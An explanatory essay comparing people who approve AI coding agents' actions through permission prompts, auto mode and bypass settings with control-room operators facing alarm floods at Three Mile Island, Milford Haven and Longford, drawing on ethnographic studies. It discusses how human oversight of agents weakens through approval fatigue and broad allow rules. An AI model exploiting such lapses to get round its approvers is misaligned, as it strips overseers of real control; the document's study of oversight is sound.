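# What control room ethnography reveals about humans approving the actions of AI agents

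## Approval prompts, alarms and the study of control rooms

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Before taking some of these actions, many agents ask a person, the approver, to allow or refuse them. This request is called an approval prompt, and the approver is usually the person who gave the agent its task. Companies that sell agents rely on approvers to catch the occasional action that would do damage. Control rooms for refineries, railways, nuclear plants and air traffic have relied on people in a similar position for decades, and researchers have spent long periods watching them work.

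### A coding task, step by step

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs in a programmer's terminal, the window for typing commands. Suppose a programmer asks it to fix a function that prints dates in the wrong order. The agent lists the project's files and searches them for the function. No approval prompt appears, because these commands belong to a fixed set that Claude Code treats as read-only. The agent then proposes a change to one file, which the programmer has to approve in the setting called Manual mode. To check the fix, it proposes running the project's tests.

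Anthropic reproduces the prompt for this last step in its guide to permissions. The prompt shows a short description, "Run the test suite", and the exact command, `npm test`. Below them is the question "Do you want to proceed?" with four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for `npm test` commands; yes, and switch to auto mode; no.

A plain yes allows the command once. Claude Code runs it, returns the output to the agent, and prompts again at the next action that needs approval. The programmer can attach a comment to the yes, but the agent receives it only after the command has run, so it can affect only what the agent does next. Refusing leaves the programmer with more to do than approving. If the programmer adds a comment to the no, the agent receives a reason for the refusal and carries on with the task. Without a comment, the agent normally stops and the programmer has to decide what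 happens next.

Answering "don't ask again" creates an allow rule, which lets a class of agent actions run without a prompt. Claude Code saves the rule for `npm test` in a settings file and applies it to every later session in that project. Anthropic offers this answer only when the prompt can display everything the new rule would allow. Programmers can also write much broader rules by hand. A rule for `git log *` allows only commands that show a project's history, while `git *` allows everything the version-control program git can do. Some development tools run whatever command follows their name. Anthropic's example is `devbox run *`, which would also allow `devbox run rm -rf .`, a command to delete a folder and its contents.

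Whoever creates an allow rule is deciding about actions that nobody has proposed yet. Even the modest rule for tests is a little open-ended, because `npm test` runs whatever script the project's configuration file lists under that name, and a person or the agent may change that script after the programmer saves the rule.

The remaining yes option switches to auto mode, in which a second model does most of the checking in the person's place and blocks actions it classifies as risky. Anthropic has made auto mode the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code, so the walk-through above describes what a programmer sees after choosing Manual mode. If the second model blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the person. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review of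 sensitive operations.

The agent can also run in bypass mode, without approval prompts. In Claude Code, one way to turn this mode on is the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag. A few especially destructive commands still trigger a prompt or a refusal by default, and rules that forbid an action still apply, but almost everything else runs immediately. Anthropic advises using bypass mode only in an isolated environment where the agent can do no damage.

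Other companies have arrived at much the same arrangement. In VS Code, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, manual approval is still the default for the company's own Copilot agents. The approver can choose "Allow Once", allow the action for the rest of the session, or choose "Always Allow"; the button for refusing, in Microsoft's *Use tools with agents*, reads "Skip". Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions* describes confirmation requests in the French company's coding agent as well. The names of the settings differ enough to cause confusion:

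| Product | The person answers prompts | An automated reviewer checks actions | Bypass mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Manual | Auto | bypassPermissions |
| Copilot agents in VS Code | Manual permissions | Assisted permissions | Allow all |
| OpenAI's Codex in VS Code | Default Permissions | Auto-Review | Full Access |

The rows are only roughly equivalent. Under Default Permissions, Codex edits files in the project and runs routine commands without asking, but it asks before accessing the internet or doing anything outside the project. Under Copilot's Assisted permissions, the person decides on any action that the reviewer does not approve, whereas Claude Code's auto mode normally reports a blocked action back to the agent and notifies the person.

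### Control rooms and alarms

In a control room, a few people monitor and steer a system that is too large or too dangerous to run up close. Refinery operators sit at screens showing temperatures, pressures, flows and tank levels. Automatic controllers make small adjustments every second or so, while the operators set the targets, watch for problems, step in when the automation can't handle a situation, and talk by radio to colleagues in the plant. Railway control room staff watch a diagram of the line and its trains, and talk to drivers and signallers.

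An alarm is a signal that requires a response from the operator. For example, engineers might set a limit of 85 per cent on the level of a storage tank. When the liquid passes that mark, a horn sounds and a new line flashes in the alarm list on the operator's screen. The operator presses a button to acknowledge the alarm. The horn then stops, and the line stays on the screen but no longer flashes.

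Acknowledging a tank's high-level alarm silences it and records the time in the plant's log, but does not stop the liquid rising. The level keeps going up until the operator closes a valve, stops a pump or sends someone to look, and the alarm stays on the list at least until the level drops back below the limit. Someone reading the log later can tell that the button was pressed at, say, 3:12 a.m., but not whether the operator read the line, understood it and formed a plan, or just wanted the noise to stop.

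Approving a prompt has a more direct effect, since it runs the command, but it is equally weak evidence about the person. A record that an approver allowed `npm test` at a certain time doesn't show whether they looked at the command. Finding out requires watching people at work, questioning them, or testing them with a prompt they should reject.

### Ways of studying the work

Ethnography is the long observation of people where they live or work. An ethnographer in a control room sits in on shifts for weeks or months, takes notes, often records sound and video, and asks the staff to explain what they have just done. A major interest is how the staff's everyday work differs from the written procedure.

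Computer-supported cooperative work, or CSCW, is the field that brought this method into the design of computer systems. It grew out of the 1980s, when networked computers and shared software gave people new ways to work together at a distance. *Control Rooms* (Martin, 2011) recounts how sociologists who joined the field argued that anyone who wants to build a system to support joint work should first find out how people manage that work now. Control rooms suited these sociologists well because the staff and their varied equipment were all in one place and mistakes could have grave consequences. From the late 1980s, a group at Lancaster University studied air traffic control, and another at King's College London studied the control of the London Underground.

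Martin's own fieldwork, in ambulance control, gives an example of what the method finds. Each dispatcher was responsible for one area but could see the state of every ambulance in the region. A dispatcher with little to do would look over a neighbour's workload and offer to help. On bad days the whole group, including supervisors, pooled what they knew about road conditions and how stressed the drivers were. An organisation chart that gave each dispatcher one area would leave out all of this, and so would a new computer system built from the chart.

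The Lancaster computer scientists found it hard to turn such observations into a design. They tried to build prototypes for air traffic control from the field notes, hoping to keep the features that made the existing work succeed, but they did not produce a system that controllers used. "Faltering from Ethnography to Design" is their published account of the attempt.

In human-factors experiments, by contrast, the researcher invents the situation, perhaps by putting two groups of pilots in a simulator with different displays, and counts how many in each group notice a planted fault. Because only the display differs, a gap between the groups is good evidence that the display caused it. But the situation is somewhat artificial, because participants know they are in a study, the session lasts hours rather than years, and faults occur far more often than in real life.

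An accident inquiry starts with a disaster and works backwards through logs, wreckage and testimony. It can often compel companies to hand over documents that no ethnographer would be shown, but it directly examines only the day on which things went wrong. If operators had ignored the same alarm on three hundred earlier shifts without harm, the inquiry may have to reconstruct those shifts from memory and paperwork, and the habit can look much stranger in hindsight than it did to the operators. Ethnographers watch ordinary shifts directly, but they study few sites and are very unlikely to be in the room for a disaster.

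This reference uses evidence from experiments, inquiries and ethnography. An experiment can show that a display makes people miss a fault, and an inquiry can show that a missed fault destroyed a plant. Neither is much good at explaining why competent people found their everyday way of working sensible.

### Why compare approvers with operators

A person approving an AI agent's actions and a control room operator handling alarms both face a stream of requests from a machine. Most of the requests are harmless and a few are serious, but they look much the same. Suppose an approver answers two hundred prompts in a week and one of them would delete something valuable. Saying yes without reading is the right answer 199 times, and reading each prompt carefully takes a little time and almost always makes no difference. An operator who acknowledges alarms without looking into them is responding to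 similar odds.

Research on agents has already made this connection. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the user of an agent has to pursue their own goal while also granting permissions, judging whether each step is accurate and safe, and anticipating its possible consequences. They call it approval fatigue when people answer prompt after prompt and stop paying close attention. Theirs is a position paper and reports no new experiment. It draws on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does by itself, the less practised and informed is the person who must take over when it fails.

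Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, likewise trace the questions about human oversight to decades of research in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production, though they think the scale and opacity of current AI systems raise new ones. They define oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when necessary, and consider it effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, a prompt that everyone approves without reading is ineffective. Gaube and colleagues consider it worse than nothing in one respect, because badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so, and create an illusion of control.

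Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which appears in full on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, override or stop them, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, applies this duty from 2 December 2027 to a list of high-risk uses that includes recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The duty covers an AI agent only if it falls into one of those classes.

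It is uncertain how far findings about operators apply to approvers, partly because operators are trained employees working shifts, while approvers are often alone with a laptop. Martin is cautious even about applying findings from one control room to another. He thinks the accumulated studies help researchers analyse new settings by comparison, but not that they predict what a researcher will find there. The predictions about approvers in this reference go beyond this use of the studies and are its own inferences. Each of the next five sections ends with one numbered prediction, and later sections test all five against the usage data, interviews and experiments of 2025 and 2026.

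## Alarm floods, 1979 to 1998

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, as designed. A relief valve that had opened to let off pressure then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for two hours and 22 minutes. The operators believed the valve was shut because a light on their panel showed that the electric power used to open it was off.

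More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. According to the President's Commission that investigated it, the control room had no system for suppressing unimportant alarms so that the operators could concentrate on the rest. At 4.11 a.m., an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the containment building, a clear sign of a leak, but the operators did not work out where the water was coming from. Craig Faust, one of the two operators at the panel, later told the Commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away because it gave them no useful information.

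Other investigations had blamed the accident on operator error. The Commission agreed that the operators made it serious by cutting back the emergency cooling, but it also blamed poor training, confusing procedures and the reactor supplier's failure to pass on a warning from an earlier, similar accident. It thought the control room might be adequate for normal operation but "seriously deficient under accident conditions". The alarms were one of many problems, so it is hard to say how much harm they did by themselves.

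Engineers call this an alarm flood, a period when alarms arrive faster than operators can understand and act on them. Many of the alarms may be accurate, since a single fault can cause several real changes. When a pump stops, for instance, the flow beyond it drops, the tank behind it fills and temperatures further along begin to drift, and each change can set off its own alarm. A nuisance alarm needs no action from the operator and can occur even on a quiet shift, perhaps because somebody set its limit too close to the normal reading. Nuisance alarms add to the number in a flood, and before it begins they give operators a lot of practice in dismissing alarms.

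### Milford Haven

The Commission had found little sign of modern information technology at Three Mile Island. The Texaco refinery at Milford Haven, in Wales, had a computer-based control system in 1994, when its operators faced an alarm flood that lasted for hours. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work in Britain, published its investigation in 1997. The control system had recorded its alarms, so investigators could determine how many the operators had received and when.

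On the morning of Sunday 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire in the unit that distils crude oil. The storm also disturbed other parts of the refinery, and that morning the staff shut down the neighbouring units one after another. The only one they kept running was the fluidised catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol.

HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* traces the explosion to a vessel in this unit. The valve on the vessel's outlet had stuck shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing in until the vessel was full, and could then escape only through the pressure-relief system, which led towards the flare. The flare is the stack where a refinery burns off unwanted gas, and a knock-out drum in front of it catches any liquid. This drum also filled up, partly because the refinery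 had altered the drum's pump-out system some years before.

Liquid then surged into the drum's outlet pipe, which was not designed to carry it. The pipe was already corroded (Marsh, 2020, *Flare Knockout Drum Outlet Line Rupture*), and it broke at a bend. About 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour escaped and exploded after reaching an ignition source 110 metres away. The explosion injured 26 people and killed nobody, though many more people would have been on the site on a weekday. The repairs cost about £48 million.

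An operator could have found the fault by comparing the flow into the vessel with the flow out. If a vessel takes in 50 tonnes of liquid an hour and lets none out, it is filling up, whatever the screen shows about its outlet valve. But the control system had no overview display of the process that would have made the mismatch obvious. To notice it, an operator had to suspect the vessel, find the separate readings and compare them while the alarms kept coming.

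The refinery had configured 2,040 alarms and labelled 87 per cent of them "high priority". Many of these only gave information, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, a guide by a former HSE inspector. The refinery had no policy for setting alarm priorities and no control over how many alarms people added.

A high-priority label is of little use to an operator when nearly every alarm has it. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that 20 of the 2,040 alarms were critical to safety and that all 20 had the label. An operator who picked an alarm at random from the whole list would have a 1.0 per cent chance of finding a critical one. Picking only from the high-priority alarms would raise the chance to 1.1 per cent. If the refinery had kept the label for 5 per cent of its alarms, a share that later guidance recommends, the chance would have been about 20 per cent. The calculation ignores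 the fact that some alarms sound far more often than others, but the label at Milford Haven would have been almost useless for any plausible number of critical alarms.

For several hours after the lightning strike, alarms arrived at an estimated rate of one every two to three seconds. The most important alarm sounded at 12.56, about 25 minutes before the explosion, when the liquid in the flare drum reached its high level. That was probably enough time to stop feeding the cracking unit, which HSE thought the refinery should have shut down anyway. HSE's investigators found no evidence that anyone saw the alarm. At the estimated rate, another 500 to 750 alarms would have followed it before the explosion.

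In the last 10.7 minutes the control system presented 275 alarms, or one every 2.3 seconds. Even if the two operators had divided them perfectly, each would have had 4.7 seconds per alarm. In that time, according to Human Factors 101, a person has to detect the alarm, diagnose its cause, work out a response and carry it out. If each alarm had taken ten seconds, which is very quick for all four steps, the operators would have dealt with 128 and left 147 untouched.

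Operators could still press the button that silenced an alarm. *Key lessons from incidents related to alarm management* (2020), a bulletin from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre, describes operators cancelling alarms because they were a nuisance, "without necessarily recognising what they meant". The alarm record can't show which alarms they understood. Cancelling was reasonable either way, because a horn that sounds every two seconds makes it hard to talk or think, and pressing the button brought some quiet.

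Besides the alarms, which did not themselves break the pipe, HSE blamed poor maintenance, a badly assessed modification and the attempt to keep the unit running. Researchers commissioned by HSE visited 15 chemical and power plants and surveyed 96 control room operators. They concluded in 1998 that the Milford Haven refinery's alarm problems were widespread in industry.

### Longford

On 25 September 1998, an explosion at Esso's gas plant at Longford in Victoria, Australia, killed two men and injured eight. Most of Victoria lost its gas supply for about two weeks. The state government set up a Royal Commission, which heard evidence of 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift, a figure that writers on alarms have repeated ever since.

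*Assessing Longford Gas Plant 1 Staffing Arrangements* (Conlin and O'Meara, 2004) takes its alarm figure from the evidence of the panel operator, who ran the plant from the control room. The figure works out to 12 alarms a minute, or one every five seconds for the whole shift. That is about half the final rate at Milford Haven, but Longford had one panel operator, who also answered two or three telephones, recorded who was off sick and managed the roster.

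In a passage that Human Factors 101 quotes, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins explains that Esso's investigators counted the 8,500 alarms after an earlier incident, not after the explosion. He puts the normal load at "at least three or four hundred a day", or about one alarm every four minutes. Conlin and O'Meara give a higher range, from hundreds to thousands in 12 hours. By either estimate, the shift with 8,500 alarms was a bad one, but the plant got through it without a disaster.

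Bob Weiss, an engineer on the Royal Commission's technical team, described the day itself in the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2018). The operators ran about 70 per cent of the plant from the original 1969 control panel, which raised fairly few alarms that morning. A newer, computerised system controlled a separate unit that recovered liquids from the gas. That unit shut down at 9.37, and for the next hour or so its control system raised an alarm every few minutes. Three operators spent an hour and a half trying to restart the unit, although its only purpose was to make the plant more efficient.

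Meanwhile the plant's supply of warm oil had failed, and a heat exchanger had cooled to about minus 48 degrees Celsius, cold enough to make its steel brittle. The exchanger broke when the staff let warm oil back in. Weiss thinks, with hindsight, that they should have ignored the liquids unit, but that was the unit that kept sounding alarms.

Somebody had silenced a more important alarm hours earlier. During the night, liquid in one of the plant's tall absorber vessels had risen past its alarm limit, and at 5.51 it went above the range that the instrument could measure. Overflow from this vessel helped to chill the heat exchanger. The alarm was still active but silent when the day shift took over at seven, and the night shift did not mention it in a handover that lasted less than ten minutes.

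Routine practice at the plant made such an omission easy. If the panel operator was busy or out of the room, a supervisor, an outside operator or even a maintenance worker might acknowledge an alarm for him, sometimes without telling him. The IChemE Safety Centre adds that the display could show only a limited number of alarms, so new ones pushed older ones onto a page that nobody was looking at.

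The staff also ran the plant "routinely in alarm mode", as Hopkins (2003) puts it in *An AcciMap of the Esso Australia Gas Plant Explosion*. They let readings stay beyond their alarm limits to cope with the plant's other problems. Hopkins believes this made them less sensitive to alarms in general and led to the mistake with a bypass valve that began the accident. His explanation is plausible, though he admits that judging what would have happened otherwise is partly speculation. The Royal Commission's findings support his claim that the staff became less sensitive to alarms. Clarke (2000), in *Longford Royal Commission into the Explosion and Fire*, lists "no attention to alarms" among the practices the Commission found to be common at the plant.

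Better alarms might not have prevented the Longford accident. The Royal Commission's main finding was that the operators had never learned that losing the warm oil was dangerous, and they took it for a production problem. They did not know that cold steel could shatter, so even a prominent low-temperature alarm might not have alerted them to the danger.

### Three different problems

The usual summary of these accidents, that the operators had too many alarms, combines three problems. Solving one can leave the others just as bad.

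The most obvious problem is the rate. At one alarm every 2.3 seconds, two operators could not have kept up even if every alarm had been important and clearly worded. The remedy is to present fewer alarms or have more people answer them.

Operators also need to be able to tell serious alarms from minor ones. The morning of the Longford explosion is the best evidence that this problem is separate from the alarm rate, because alarms came only every few minutes and the operators had time to consider each one. But nothing marked the alarms from the liquids unit as unimportant, and the far more serious alarm on the absorber had become a silent entry on a panel. At Milford Haven the operators had the same problem, and alarms also came too fast. Halving the number of alarms there would have given each operator about nine seconds per alarm, and the flare drum alarm would still have looked no more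 important than the others.

Operators also lacked a view of the whole process. An alarm goes off when one measurement crosses one limit, but some dangers are visible only when someone puts several measurements together. At Three Mile Island the panel showed the pressure and temperature of the cooling water, which together meant that the water was turning to steam. No instrument showed this directly, and the operators did not make the connection for hours. Suppressing the unimportant alarms would have given them more time to think, but it would not have shown them the steam. Likewise, a short and well-ordered alarm list at Milford Haven would not have corrected the display on which a closed valve appeared open.

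After Milford Haven, HSE addressed the first two problems by recommending that a plant have no more alarms than an operator can effectively monitor, and that safety-critical alarms be distinguishable from the others. It also recommended that the ultimate safety of a plant not depend on an operator's response to an alarm. Human Factors 101, written by a former inspector, explains that even if the equipment works perfectly, people will sometimes fail to notice an alarm, misread its cause or respond too late.

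None of this evidence shows how often operators ignore alarms without harm, because inquiries investigate accidents. The Longford plant had run for 28 years without another major disaster. Silencing alarms without looking into them was safe on nearly every shift, so it must have seemed safe to the people who worked there.

People who approve an agent's actions face the same three problems, but to different degrees. The rate of requests is the least comparable, because an agent normally waits for an answer, whereas liquid keeps filling a drum. Approvers who hurry do so mainly because the task is stopped until they respond. Requests are hard to tell apart in almost the same way that alarms were. In Claude Code's Manual mode, a request to run some tests and a request to run a destructive command can appear in the same box, with the same question underneath and nearly the same answers. Each prompt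 also shows only one command, so the approver has to remember what the agent has already done to judge where the work is heading.

The accidents suggest that people who receive many prompts read each one less carefully than people who receive few, and that they do not reliably stop a dangerous request that looks like the others. Evidence that either is untrue of approvers would count against applying the lesson of the alarm floods to them.

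The first prediction is that as prompts multiply, approvers will answer them to get them out of the way, and will approve a dangerous request that looks like the others.

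## What ethnographers saw in control rooms, 1987 to 1997

From the late 1980s, ethnographers watched and recorded control room staff on ordinary days. Inquiries into alarm floods reveal little about how staff catch mistakes on those days. A slightly earlier study of people struggling with a photocopier helps introduce the ethnographers' findings. It shows how much a machine can miss when it tracks someone's work through only a few signals. An approver who sees an AI agent's commands one at a time is in a similar position.

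### What the photocopier could detect

In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985), an anthropologist at Xerox, studied one of the company's copiers. Customers had complained that it was too complicated, which puzzled the designers, who thought it fairly simple. She watched new users in offices for about 20 hours. They were visibly confused, and she couldn't tell what had gone wrong either, so she used video for her main study. Her report became a book in 1987.

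By the time of the main study, Xerox had attached a computer to the copier to guide people through the job. According to Duguid's *On rereading* (2013), the reasoning was that if users could not understand the machine, engineers could build one that understood them.

The user first answered questions on a screen, such as whether the original was a bound document. The system treated the answers as the user's goal and selected a fixed procedure for reaching it. It then displayed the instructions a few at a time. Each display ended with an action that the copier's sensors could detect, such as closing a cover or pressing Start, and the next display appeared when the sensors detected it.

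The sensors could not pick up what the users said to each other, the print on a page, or whether anyone had understood an instruction. Suchman compares this to watching the users through a keyhole.

One pair of users wanted four copies of a document several pages long. Older copiers took one page at a time, and the pair put only the first page into the feeder. The display asked for all the pages, but there is no sign that they read it. The copier moved on to the next display because its sensors detected paper in the feeder. The pair pressed Start and got four copies of page one.

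"So it made four of the first?" one of them asked, and looked at the display. It showed only that the copies had been made, which she took as a yes. She removed page one and put in page two. The copier needed an empty feeder to finish the job, so the display showed an instruction to remove the original. She read this as a description of what she had just done. The users then waited for the copier to continue, which it could not do until they emptied the feeder.

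Anyone nearby who knew the copier would have understood the problem from her question. The sensors had detected no error, and the users hadn't noticed one either, because a new instruction had followed each of their actions. Suchman found that users took a new instruction as confirmation that they had done the last step correctly, much as people in conversation assume they have been understood when the other person moves on. Several pairs closed the wrong cover, which sent the copier back to an earlier instruction. One pair mistook the earlier instruction for the next step and concluded that they must have done the previous step correctly.

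The system also caused false alarms. Two users who had asked for five copies got one and thought something had failed, but it was a master copy from which the copier would later make the five. The copier could not detect that they were worried, so it displayed the next step of the procedure.

In another episode, the copier had no record of what its users had already done. Two users had turned a bound document into loose pages, but their copies came out in the wrong order, so they started again. They had left their original answers unchanged, so the display instructed them to set up the copier for a bound document. They expected it to skip ahead once it detected that they had already done those steps. When it did not, one of them tried opening and closing part of the copier to make it "think we're done", but she moved the wrong part. According to Suchman, moving the cover would have worked,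 because the system checked only whether it had moved. The pair finally got round the problem by changing their answer to say that the document was not bound.

### Plans and situated action

Suchman's larger argument is about how plans relate to what people do. She opens with the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin's comparison of two kinds of navigator. A European navigator plots a course and tries to stay on it. A navigator from Truk, a group of islands in the Pacific, sets off towards an island and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water on the hull. He can point to his destination at any moment but cannot describe his course.

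Suchman argues that all purposeful action is fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's, even when people have a plan. She calls it situated action, meaning that people work out what to do in the circumstances they meet, and a plan is one of the things they use. She likens a plan to a map. A traveller still has to look at the ground and match the map to it, and no map is detailed enough to make this unnecessary. The copier's designers had treated the plan as though it determined what users did.

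She thinks plans have some use. In Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator*, she recalls arguing that people make plans and refer to them, but that a plan "doesn't literally get you from here to there".

The tapes are strong evidence that a system with a fixed plan and a few sensors can badly misread what its users are doing. They are weaker evidence for a general theory of human action, which would need support from much more than one copier. They can't show how often the system failed, because Suchman chose first-time users and tasks she knew gave newcomers trouble. She reports that the system frequently gave people the help they needed.

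One of its more successful sessions depended on a second person, who read the instructions aloud while her partner worked the copier. When the partner struggled with a latch, the reader repeated the instruction to lift it and read on only once it had opened. She offered to reread the next instruction before her partner asked. The designers had wanted the computer to do this, but unlike the computer, the reader could see her partner's hands. People in control rooms watch each other in much the same way, often while doing a different job themselves.

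### Following a colleague's work

Railway control rooms have detailed procedures and a clear allocation of tasks, as Heath and Luff (2000) note in *Team work*. But when the two sociologists studied the control rooms of the London Underground, they found that staff relied heavily on practices that no procedure described. In *Collaboration and control*, Heath and Luff (1992) suggest that new technology may fail in workplaces because its designers overlook such practices.

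In the Bakerloo line's control room, a controller managed the gaps between trains and tried to keep the trains to the timetable. An information assistant at the same desk made announcements to passengers. Both could see a diagram of the line in front of them, with lights showing the position of each train. They also had telephones and pictures from cameras on the platforms.

The timetable was a plan in Suchman's sense. After a delay, the controller might swap the order of two trains or change the destination of one, and the assistant then had to tell passengers. The controller seldom stopped to explain. According to Martin, the assistant listened to the controller's calls to drivers and prepared announcements while the calls were still going on.

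Controllers helped their assistants keep track of the work by wording calls so that the assistants could follow them, or by looking pointedly at the line diagram. AcaWiki's *Collaborative Activity and Technological Design*, a summary of Heath and Luff's first paper on the Underground, describes controllers muttering numbers to themselves as they reworked the timetable. This let the assistant follow the changes without either of them starting a conversation. This is mutual monitoring, in which people who share a room follow each other's work by seeing and overhearing it, and make their own work easy to follow.

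In one episode from the 1991 paper, a controller was on the telephone while a crisis developed on the train line. The assistant noticed the crisis and saw that the controller was not dealing with it. This required attention to the controller and to the trains, which were the controller's job. Interrupting the call or giving the driver an order would have intruded on the controller's job, so the assistant instead looked rapidly back and forth between the line diagram and a monitor, conspicuously enough to attract attention. The glances could convey a lot because they would lead the controller to a display that both of them knew how to read.

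The staff often corrected each other with signals as slight as a glance. AcaWiki attributes this restraint to respect for the boundaries between their roles. It presumably also made correction easier, since an assistant who turned out to be wrong had done no more than glance.

Ambulance control was louder. *The Interactional Affordances of Technology* (Martin, Bowers and Wastell, 1997) describes the English control room in which dispatchers looked over one another's workloads. Four dispatchers and two supervisors managed 30 to 70 ambulances for a region of about 2.5 million people. The researchers spent about 40 person-days there in 1996, sitting beside the staff and asking about the work when there was time.

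On one occasion, an ambulance crew radioed a dispatcher because they could not find a way through to a road accident. She nudged the dispatcher next to her, who started discussing where the ambulance was and how it could reach the accident. A third dispatcher, sitting further away, joined in. They opened a street atlas, and a supervisor standing behind them added suggestions. The first dispatcher then asked the second to take over the call, and the second gave the crew the new directions.

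The third dispatcher and the supervisor joined in without being asked. They could help because they had been half-listening while doing something else, and already knew enough to be useful. If the first dispatcher had been alone, she would have had to recognise that she needed help, find someone, and explain the accident, the route and the crew's difficulty before getting any advice.

Staff could help each other with even less talk. One supervisor told a dispatcher, whose back was turned, "I've got that Moss-way job," and the dispatcher glanced round to acknowledge it. The dispatcher would then know why the incident on the screen changed from waiting to active a moment later.

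At Longford, colleagues sometimes acknowledged alarms for the panel operator without making a remark like this, which could leave him unaware of an alarm he might have investigated.

Martin and colleagues contrast their noisy room with the almost seamless coordination that Heath and Luff describe. A dispatcher might mutter, sigh or ask a question aloud and get no response. With six people nearby, it was not always clear whom she was addressing, and a supervisor might miss the request in the noise or wave her away because he was busy. Staff sometimes had to move from a glance to a gesture to a direct plea before anyone helped, and they complained about the shouting at busy times. Mutual monitoring worked well enough for the service to function, but it took attention and sometimes failed when people needed it most.

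### Paper strips and shared screens

At the time of the Lancaster studies, air traffic controllers kept track of aircraft with flight strips, narrow pieces of paper that each carried the details of one flight, including its number, route and times. When a controller changed an aircraft's instructions, someone amended the strip by hand. According to Martin, the team could tell from the alterations how the flight had changed and who had made each decision. Controllers could also pull a strip out of line with its neighbours, "cocking it out", to show everyone that the flight needed attention.

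The strips stood together where the staff could see them all at a glance, so a controller could check one aircraft's history and the traffic around it without opening anything or asking anyone.

The Lancaster researchers also thought that handling the strips helped controllers pay attention. To put a new strip in its place, a controller had to read it and compare it with the others, which gave them a chance to notice, for example, that two aircraft would cross the same point at the same height a minute apart. Writing a new height on a strip made the controller look again at that flight.

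A computer could easily place and update electronic strips, sparing controllers the handwriting, which an engineer might reasonably regard as a chore. The researchers warned that this would also remove the occasions on which controllers looked at each aircraft. Every strip might then be accurate and up to date, but the controller might not have read some of them. The argument is plausible, but it rests on observation. Fieldwork can show controllers reading strips as they place them, but measuring how many conflicts they would miss if a computer did the placing would take an experiment.

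The ambulance room had replaced most of its paper with computers but kept much of what made the strips useful. A large wall screen listed every ambulance in the region, with those on emergencies in red, those on less urgent jobs in green, and available ones without colour. On a Friday night the staff could see from the amount of red that they were running out of ambulances. A second large screen listed the incidents. Everyone looked at the same two screens, so a short remark was usually enough to identify an ambulance or incident.

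The room also had a more sophisticated display, a moving map of the ambulances, which the manufacturers promoted as their main attraction. Dispatchers rarely used it and had turned it away from themselves. According to Martin and colleagues, one of its main uses was to impress visitors. The map showed only part of the region at once, much of it empty streets and countryside, and dispatchers had to scroll to find an ambulance.

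The dispatchers' own screens were old-fashioned, with no mouse or windows, and users could not rearrange them. The researchers thought this helped supervisors. Because every dispatcher's list had the same layout, a supervisor looking over someone's shoulder could assume that any visible difference came from the work, without first having to figure out how that dispatcher had arranged the screen.

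People who share a room can also see how a colleague uses a computer. Martin and colleagues point out that staff could tell whether a dispatcher had glanced at a screen or was studying it closely. An alarm log doesn't record this, but someone at the next desk may know that the operator was on the phone and pressed the button without turning round.

People need background knowledge to interpret some of what a shared display shows. On the Underground, according to AcaWiki, staff needed to know about the crises and timetable changes since the shift began, knowledge that Heath and Luff call the "natural history of the day". A train in an odd position might be a fault, or the controller might have sent it there twenty minutes earlier, and someone who had just walked in could not tell which from the lights on the display.

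### When the nearest ambulance is the wrong one

The ambulance room used a process much like an approval prompt. When someone phoned for an ambulance, a call operator typed in the address and the type of incident. The incident appeared on a dispatcher's screen while the operator was still taking the other details. The dispatcher opened it and saw a list of ambulances, with the nearest free one marked in blue. She could choose that one or another, then send the details to the crew.

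Dispatchers often took the suggestion. Government targets put them under pressure to be quick, requiring 95 per cent of ambulances to be moving within three minutes of an emergency call. But Martin and colleagues think it would have been negligent to accept the suggestion without considering what the computer had left out. The nearest ambulance in a straight line might be on the wrong side of a motorway. Its crew might be overdue for a meal, near the end of a shift or just back from a harrowing accident. Sending it might leave a whole district without cover.

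Suppose two calls come in an hour apart from the same street, for the same kind of injury, and the computer suggests the same ambulance both times. At the first call, three other ambulances are free nearby, and the dispatcher accepts the suggestion at once. By the second, those three are out, and sending this one would leave no ambulance within reach of the next emergency. She might send one from further away, or ask a neighbouring district to provide cover first. The two suggestions look identical on the screen, and the second is doubtful only because of what else is happening in the region.

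The researchers found no fixed ranking of these considerations. A missed meal mattered on a quiet afternoon but much less after a serious crash, and crews argued with dispatchers over the radio about their breaks. The considerations conflicted most at the busiest times, when dispatchers had the least time to weigh them. Help from supervisors, who had an overview of the region, and from less busy dispatchers was especially useful then.

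This made Martin and colleagues sceptical of systems that would dispatch ambulances automatically. They could see no end to the list of relevant considerations, and staff decided how much many of these mattered by talking to each other. They did not rule out better algorithms, but they wanted them only to make recommendations, which dispatchers could overrule. The service consistently beat its response targets, so human judgement was compatible with speed, but the study does not establish that mutual monitoring was why the service beat them.

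In all these rooms, people judged a decision by how it fitted into work already under way. Colleagues who had no formal duty to check a decision often noticed when it did not fit, because they were following the same work for their own purposes. The Underground assistant watched the trains to make announcements, and so could see when the controller had missed something.

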